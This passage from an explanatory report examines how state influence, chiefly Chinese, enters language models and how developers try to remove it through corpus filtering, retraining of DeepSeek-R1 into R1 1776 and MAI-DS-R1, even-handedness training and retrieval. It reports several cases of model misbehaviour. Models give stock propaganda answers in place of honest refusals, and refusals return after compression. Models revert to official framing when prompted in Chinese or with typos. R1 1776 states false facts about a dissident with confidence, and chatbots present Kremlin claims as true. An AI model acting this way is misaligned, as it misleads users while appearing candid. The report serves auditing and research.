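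The average lean could be neutral in both versions, even though the model wrote like an activist for one side or the other before post-training. Post-training removed partisan language in this test but created a preference in Bladon and Bent's. The test format probably explains part of the contrast. Tam points out that a forced choice makes a balanced answer impossible, so it can't distinguish a political preference from a habit of choosing one way.

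Allowing neutral answers can make a model appear less consistent after post-training. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models on politicians' social media posts, found that post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Gemma's agreement fell from 60.8% to 49.5%, but when the researchers excluded neutral and unsure answers, it was almost the same before and after post-training, at 67.8% and 68.2%.

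Base models also differ from one another. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied how misleading hints change a model's answers. It left the Qwen base model out of one main comparison because its answers changed so differently from those of base models in four other families. Bladon and Bent's most important result depends on a Qwen base model, so it would be worth repeating with a model family whose training history is public.

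### State-shaped text in post-training

Even if a model's preference for China first appears in post-training, the examples used there may still reflect state influence, through China's rules on training data or through the news that human graders read.

Developers increasingly train models on answers from other models, which can spread one company's restrictions to another's product. *R1dacted* (2025) tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. Two of the six were built on Meta's Llama, so they combine an American company's pretraining with examples from a company subject to Chinese rules. One recorded refusal opens with a statement that the model is DeepSeek-R1, which the smaller model almost certainly learned from those examples.

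*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) observes that manipulated public data can influence a model without its developer's knowledge. If a developer builds its post-training examples from Chinese websites or a Chinese model's answers, a comparison with the base version will correctly show that the change occurred in post-training, but it would be misleading to attribute the change to people rather than data.

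Later stages of post-training also build on earlier ones. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances of models that first learned to imitate example answers and then trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. When the comparisons favoured a stance the model already tended to take after the first stage, a common training method strengthened it. When they favoured the opposite stance, the model moved only part of the way towards it.

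*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in one line of models at four stages. Its measure of bias rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8%, 46.2% and 51.5% over three stages of post-training. About a third of the final bias was present after pretraining, and the rest appeared during post-training. The study isn't about China, and its percentages can't be applied to state influence. They do suggest that pretraining and post-training often both contribute, and that later stages may amplify bias from earlier ones.

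### What a tester can learn with more access

Anyone who can use a chatbot can compare its answers in different languages, or compare them with answers from other models or from the same model hosted by another company. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to DeepSeek-R1 and several other models. R1's answers differed markedly from the other models' answers, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon did not. Differences between hosts can reveal restrictions that come from a particular service rather than from the training text. The comparison models were mostly Western, though, and the paper notes that Chinese ones might have given a different result.

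Answers alone can't show whether a closed model learned to refuse or a separate filter blocked its reply. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 to explain the difference. In the official app, filters on the company's servers can interrupt or overwrite an answer, and the model was also post-trained under state rules. A tester without the weights (the model's parameters) sees only the combined result, as in the 37-country audit.

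A tester who has a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, measure the probabilities of answers it never gives, and search for differences between models without choosing a topic in advance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal activity of different models and found a component associated with alignment with the Chinese government in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Such a component could come from pre-training or post-training, so the tester also needs the base version to determine which. Even with both versions, the tester doesn't know which documents the model learned from.

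Access to the training data fills that gap. A tester can count state media documents, as Li and colleagues did, measure political stances, as Ceron and colleagues did, and check whether a supposed base model's training text included instructions. But counting documents gives only a correlation, so finding out what the text caused requires a training experiment like the one with Llama 2.

Bladon and Bent propose that the next step is to test models like OLMo, whose developers release snapshots from each stage of training. The training data is also public, so researchers could trace a preference from the documents through each stage to the final answers. However, OLMo 3's data is mostly English, which makes it poorly suited to studying the influence of Chinese state media. The Chinese models with the clearest slant have public weights, but their developers haven't disclosed enough about the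 training for researchers to trace preferences in the same way.

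## Attempts to undo each kind of influence

A developer can try to remove a slant without knowing which stage of training produced it. Before pretraining, the developer can leave state-shaped text out of the corpus. Later, the developer can retrain the finished model, train it to treat opposing political views alike, or add other documents to its context before it answers.

### Leaving text out of the corpus

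Developers could filter out state text with the methods of the two studies that measured it in public corpora. They could drop every page from a list of websites, such as the 1,183 addresses that Li and colleagues compiled, or every page that shares enough wording with known state articles, as measured by Waight and colleagues' similarity score. China's data standard already requires developers to screen both sources and pages for the opposite purpose, so filtering on this scale is feasible. But neither study pretrained a model on a filtered corpus, so we can only estimate how much a filter would change a model's answers.

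Blocking a list of websites is easy, but it misses most copies of state-coordinated news. Blocking every known government and news site would leave roughly 2.7 million of the 3.1 million pages that matched such news. It would also remove plenty of harmless text, such as state outlets' reports on football and the weather. The list also needs upkeep. Li and colleagues recorded the outlets' current addresses, so their list would miss pages published under older ones.

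A filter based on wording would catch the copies on company and fiction sites, but the developer first needs a collection of the state's articles, and researchers in few countries are likely to have assembled one. The filter also misses rewritten scripts, because rewriting breaks up the five-word sequences it matches.

The filter can also remove criticism. Waight and colleagues mention that news outlets outside China sometimes quote scripted articles directly. Suppose a script has 400 five-word sequences, and a critical report with 900 sequences quotes 120 of them to dispute them. The similarity is 120 ÷ √(400 × 900) = 0.2, which is just enough to count as a match, so the filter would delete the report even though 87% of it is the journalist's own writing.

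The Llama experiment comes close to testing this filter. Even general Chinese web text without near-copies of state articles made the model's answers about China more favourable, though less so than scripted news did. Filtering by wording would therefore probably weaken the slant without removing it.

Experiments on other subjects are only indirect evidence, but they suggest a filter has to be very thorough. In Graf and colleagues' experiment with planted text about companies, filtering the planted text from 0.1% of the corpus down to 0.01% would have made almost no difference before instruction training. Removing 99% of the planted text would still have left more than half of the shift. A partial filter might do more on a subject such as Xi Jinping, where more text competes with the state's.

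Filtering mostly harms languages with little other text. Dropping all state media from FineWeb-2 would remove more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages but only 0.2% of the Chinese ones. Li and colleagues note that web text in such languages is often low in quality as well as scarce, and articles by professional journalists are probably among the better parts of it. A model trained without them may write worse Uyghur or rely more on what it learned in other languages.

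Dropping only the state-controlled outlets removes fewer pages, about a tenth of those in Uyghur. The distinction between controlled and independent state media matters even more for Māori and Scottish Gaelic, which get more than 6% of their pages from state media, all of it editorially independent. A filter that dropped all state media would remove those pages without removing any government-controlled content.

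Even a perfect filter for scripted text could not restore what censorship removed. In the earlier Norland example, scripting and deletion left 250 sentences calling parliament "independent" and 10 calling it "powerless". If a developer removes all 200 scripted sentences, the counts become 50 and 10, and the probability of "independent" falls from 96% to 83%, which is still above the 50% it would have been without the state's interference.

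The developer could restore the balance by deleting another 40 sentences that say "independent", but would have to know how many the censors had removed. Deletion can't restore people who have largely disappeared from the text, as dissidents have from Baidu Baike. The developer would have to add text, such as translated foreign reporting or more writing from Taiwan, and would then have to decide whose account should fill the gap.

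### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that once a model has learned from a corpus, developers can't easily remove one influence without making the model worse. Several companies have tried a more limited goal, retraining Chinese models to answer questions they used to refuse.

The best-documented attempt is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. It is named after the year of the Declaration of Independence. In a blog post quoted by eWeek, Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's bias and censorship. According to *R1dacted*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

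Perplexity's own account of the model, its download page *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and model judges looked for evasive or "overly sanitized" answers. It also reports that the model did as well as the original in maths and reasoning. Perplexity calls the model unbiased and accurate, but a test for evasion can't establish either, because a direct answer can still be wrong or set out the official line at length.

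Independent tests support the claim about refusals. *R1dacted* used 10,030 English prompts that the original R1 censored but other companies' models did not. Only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were open refusals. The others were stock answers favourable to China, which R1 gave without the reasoning it normally writes out first. R1 1776 refused none of the prompts and gave no stock answers. But the test would not have counted a slanted answer in less standard wording as censorship, so it does not show that the official framing had gone.

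Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports the same result in more languages. Microsoft retrained R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples of its own, nearly nine times as many as Perplexity used, and another 110,000 from a public collection of safety data. It then tested its model and Perplexity's R1 1776 on 3,300 prompts, in 11 languages, that the original R1 had blocked. Microsoft's model answered 99.3% of them, matching R1 1776.

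Microsoft also scored the answers for relevance, but not for accuracy or slant, and it warns that its model may retain biases from the original. It found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a set of maths problems in Chinese, a decline that Perplexity's account does not mention. Microsoft was comparing a competitor's product with its own, but others can easily check the maths result.

It is less certain whether the retraining made R1 1776's answers accurate. *R1dacted* took 600 of the censored prompts, bypassed the original R1's restrictions so that it would answer them, and had two OpenAI models judge whether its answer or R1 1776's was more accurate. GPT-4.1 picked the original R1's answer in 58% of cases, and o3 picked it in 62.5%. These figures suggest that the retraining introduced some errors, though they don't show how many either version of R1 made.

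In one answer, R1 1776 wrote that the dissident Qin Yongmin was a student leader in the 1989 protests and co-wrote Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both statements false and the original R1's account of Qin's life correct. Missing training text can't explain these mistakes, because the original model had the right information. Perhaps the retraining rewarded confident answers about repression more than careful ones, so the model exaggerated Qin's role in famous events.

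In an early test, China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, found that the free version of R1 1776 handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English, but its Chinese answers were largely unchanged. In Chinese, the model still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China since ancient times. On human rights abuses in Xinjiang, it praised the Chinese government and dismissed the allegations as politically motivated.

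That test may not have used the same version of the model that Perplexity had evaluated. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a smaller version of R1 1776 refused ten groups of topics when compressed but answered questions on all of them when uncompressed. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely to save computing. Perplexity's service had been running a compressed version, and the company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, a month after China Media Project published its results, so it is unclear how much of the official framing the full model kept in Chinese. The return of refusals after such a minor technical change also suggests that the retraining had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it.

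Other products built on Chinese models have similar problems. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, some outside China, and found official framing in all ten. The Japanese company Abeja built its model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked Abeja's model about Xinjiang in Japanese, it eventually replied in Chinese, saying that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users built on a DeepSeek model, seemed to revert to its original training when users wrote in Chinese or made typing errors in some sensitive questions.

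These were small qualitative tests with three attempts per question, so they show that the framing can survive but not how often it does. Colville and colleagues report that it also survived in versions of DeepSeek from which developers had removed refusals by other means.

Refusals are probably easier to remove than framing, because they are a single behaviour and the model often already has the information it withholds. To change framing, a developer has to supply better answers on each subject and in each language. Colville and colleagues point out that this retraining is expensive, which discourages companies from doing it thoroughly. Some don't attempt it. China Media Project found no sign that Nvidia had adapted the version of R1 it offered to businesses. In its product information, Nvidia makes the developers who use the model responsible for adapting it.

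### Training for even-handedness

Retraining of this kind starts from a list of censored topics. Developers can also train a model to treat political views alike on any subject. Anthropic has trained Claude not to imply that one ideology is superior, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic also uses standing instructions to tell Claude not to volunteer political opinions, and to describe a view well enough that people who hold it would recognise it as their own.

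Anthropic measures the result with pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposing political sides. For example, one prompt might ask for the case for a higher minimum wage and the other for the case against it. A model that writes a careful essay for one side and a grudging paragraph for the other does badly. The automated version of the test uses thousands of prompts. These are the scores that Fortune reported in November 2025:

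| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

A single score for each model doesn't show whether the model is as balanced in Chinese or Turkmen as in English. In separate research, Anthropic compared Claude's answers across the 20 languages its users write in most, but on four scales with little connection to politics, such as warmth versus rigour and depth versus brevity.

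According to hilaryan's *One Model, Many Personalities*, a product manager's commentary on the research, Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic suggests that the uneven amount and mix of training text across languages could cause such differences, and says it isn't yet sure how much of the variation is desirable.

Paired prompts could miss a state's influence even if a developer ran them in every language. A model might write equally good essays for and against the Communist Party in Chinese, and still say that local elections are fair when asked a neutral question about them. Treating two sides equally can itself favour a government if one side is a documented event and the other is an official denial. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Anthropic published these scores, still answered more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, though its training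 may have narrowed the gap.

A developer could close the gap directly by translating questions behind the scenes or post-training the model until its answers match. Waight and colleagues object that this would remove "just a visible symptom".

The objection is strong because a model's answers can match across languages whether they are favourable or critical. If its Chinese answers are favourable and its English ones critical, the developer can close the gap by making both critical, making both favourable or settling somewhere between. DeepSeek V4 Pro already gives favourable answers in both languages. Closing the gap would also deprive researchers outside the company of one of the few tests they can run without access to the training data.

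For a reader in Taiwan, though, a less slanted answer is an improvement whatever remains inside the model. But the improvement may not last. If the cause of the slant remains in the parameters, the slant can return when another company compresses the model or builds on it, as happened with R1 1776 and NurAI. Translating through English would avoid the slant of Chinese text, but every answer would then depend on English-language sources about China, Turkmenistan or anywhere else.

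### Giving the model other documents to read

Retrieval supplies a model with outside text when it answers, without changing its training. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the same questions with and without internet access. Without access, it followed the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. With access, it gave balanced answers on some of these subjects, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch.

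On others, the online version started to use international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal, probably because of a filter. Moonshot had given this version additional training as well as a search engine, so retrieval is the likely reason for the difference, but not the only possible one.

Retrieval can also introduce a slant, because a search can return state media. To measure this, Li and colleagues used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asked which of the claimant countries a territory belonged to, in English and in the claimants' languages. The researchers gave four models articles from different sources:

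- **Wikipedia**, from an earlier version of the experiment.
- **State media in English**, which mostly addresses foreign readers.
- **State media in local languages**, which mostly addresses domestic ones.

They also varied whose state media the models could read. A question in Russian retrieved articles either from Russian outlets alone or from the outlets of every country that claimed the territory. Four models, two kinds of state media and two ways of choosing the outlets made 16 combinations.

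Retrieving Wikipedia text made the models' English answers agree more often with the reference answers in seven of eight combinations and made no difference in the other. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in eight of the 16 combinations, raised it in two and left it about the same in six. But the reference answers came from Wikipedia, which gives Wikipedia retrieval an advantage. State media often made the answers worse than no retrieval did, and this result is more informative because neither condition has that advantage.

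The researchers also measured bias by comparing how often a model agreed with the reference answers in the controlling country's language and in the other claimants' languages. Rates of 80% and 40%, for example, would give a relative difference of 100%. The difference exceeded 100% for Llama 3.1 and Command-R when the articles retrieved for each question came only from one country's English-language state media. It was smaller with local-language articles. Articles for foreign readers may present a country's case more forcefully, or models may be more easily swayed by English text, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

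Mixing the claimants' outlets reduced the bias and made answers more consistent across languages for every model and both kinds of state media, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. A developer who retrieves from both sides of a dispute may therefore get the same answer in every language without matching Wikipedia more often. The four models are old (the best was GPT-4o), and Li and colleagues leave repeating the experiment with newer ones to later work.

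Two tests from 2026 used current products and seem to contradict each other. The less favourable one, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news hardly covers. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

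Repeating a claim is not the same as endorsing it, and the two models differed much more in how they presented what they repeated.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34% (the product of the first two rows). When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral answered yes, while Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts at this question, some of Mistral's answers presented the claim as true, some reported it with or without a warning, and some did not repeat it.

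The more favourable results come from *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), which the American broadcaster NPR published in August. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, and they repeated falsehoods uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

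The choice of questions explains much of the contrast. By the time a false narrative is known well enough for a test like NPR's, journalists and fact-checkers have usually written about it, so a search is likely to find a rebuttal. GDI deliberately chose questions that lacked such coverage. When one side falsely claims to have captured a village, for example, newspapers rarely report that the village has not fallen, so nearly everything a search finds about it may come from the side making the claim. The favourable results of the earlier audit about Iran fit this explanation, because searches there found plenty of foreign-funded reporting.

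The two tests also use different standards. If we count answers that omit or flag the claim as acceptable, Claude passes in about 72% of GDI's cases and Mistral in about 43%. Neither test measures how often an ordinary user would read a false claim, because the subjects of each were chosen for a particular reason. Together they suggest that retrieval, much like the training corpus, works well where independent reporting exists and badly where it doesn't.

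GDI proposes blocking known sites from the search results. When a list excluded 191 sites, they appeared in one of 34 Claude answers, compared with 30 of the matching answers without the list. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), and the sample is too small to show whether the list affected agreement. The list would not block claims that had already spread to other sites. Filtering a corpus by website leaves most of the copied text in place for the same reason.

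### No neutral corpus to return to

Each of these tests compares a model's answers with a reference that can itself be slanted. *R1dacted* treated OpenAI's o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased on China and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the original R1's answers or R1 1776's were closer to o3-mini-high's. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1 in about 70% of cases. This could mean that the retraining made R1 more biased, but it could equally mean that R1 1776 criticised China more than o3-mini-high did, or that its style was different.

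Wikipedia is a better reference for many facts, but not for every kind of question. Li and colleagues observe that Russian state media stress who actually controls a territory, while Ukrainian state media stress which country it belongs to under international law. A question about which country Crimea "belongs to" can be about control or legal status, and which of these should count is part of the dispute. The name used for a place can also change a model's answer. When Colville and colleagues used the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, Abeja's model produced an answer acknowledging that Japan held them. Adding the Chinese name, Diaoyu, produced the claim that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times.

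Waight and colleagues mainly compare other languages with English, which they consider a reasonable stand-in for a model without the state's influence because English dominates the training text. This comparison can detect a difference, but it doesn't show that a corrected model should give the English answer. Equal scores in both languages aren't an obvious goal either. In the countries with the freest press, the GPT models were sometimes less favourable in the country's own language than in English, so a free press doesn't necessarily produce equal scores.

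Literally undoing a state's influence would mean training on the text people would have written without it. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments fully captures that alternative. Nobody can collect the essays that people were afraid to write. Chinese authors writing freely would still have disagreed with one another, and some would have praised the government.

Developers can pursue a more limited goal when they have a basis for comparison. Russian Wikipedia is still online, so a developer could replace each article that Ruwiki's editors rewrote with its original. For refusals, a developer can compare the model's responses to matching requests. A model that helps with a petition in Lyon should also help with the same petition in Wuhan, perhaps with a warning about the risk. Documents can settle factual questions, such as whether Qin Yongmin helped to write Charter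 08. Whether Mao Zedong was a great leader is a matter of judgment, so a developer can only choose a standard to compare answers with and tell users which one it chose.
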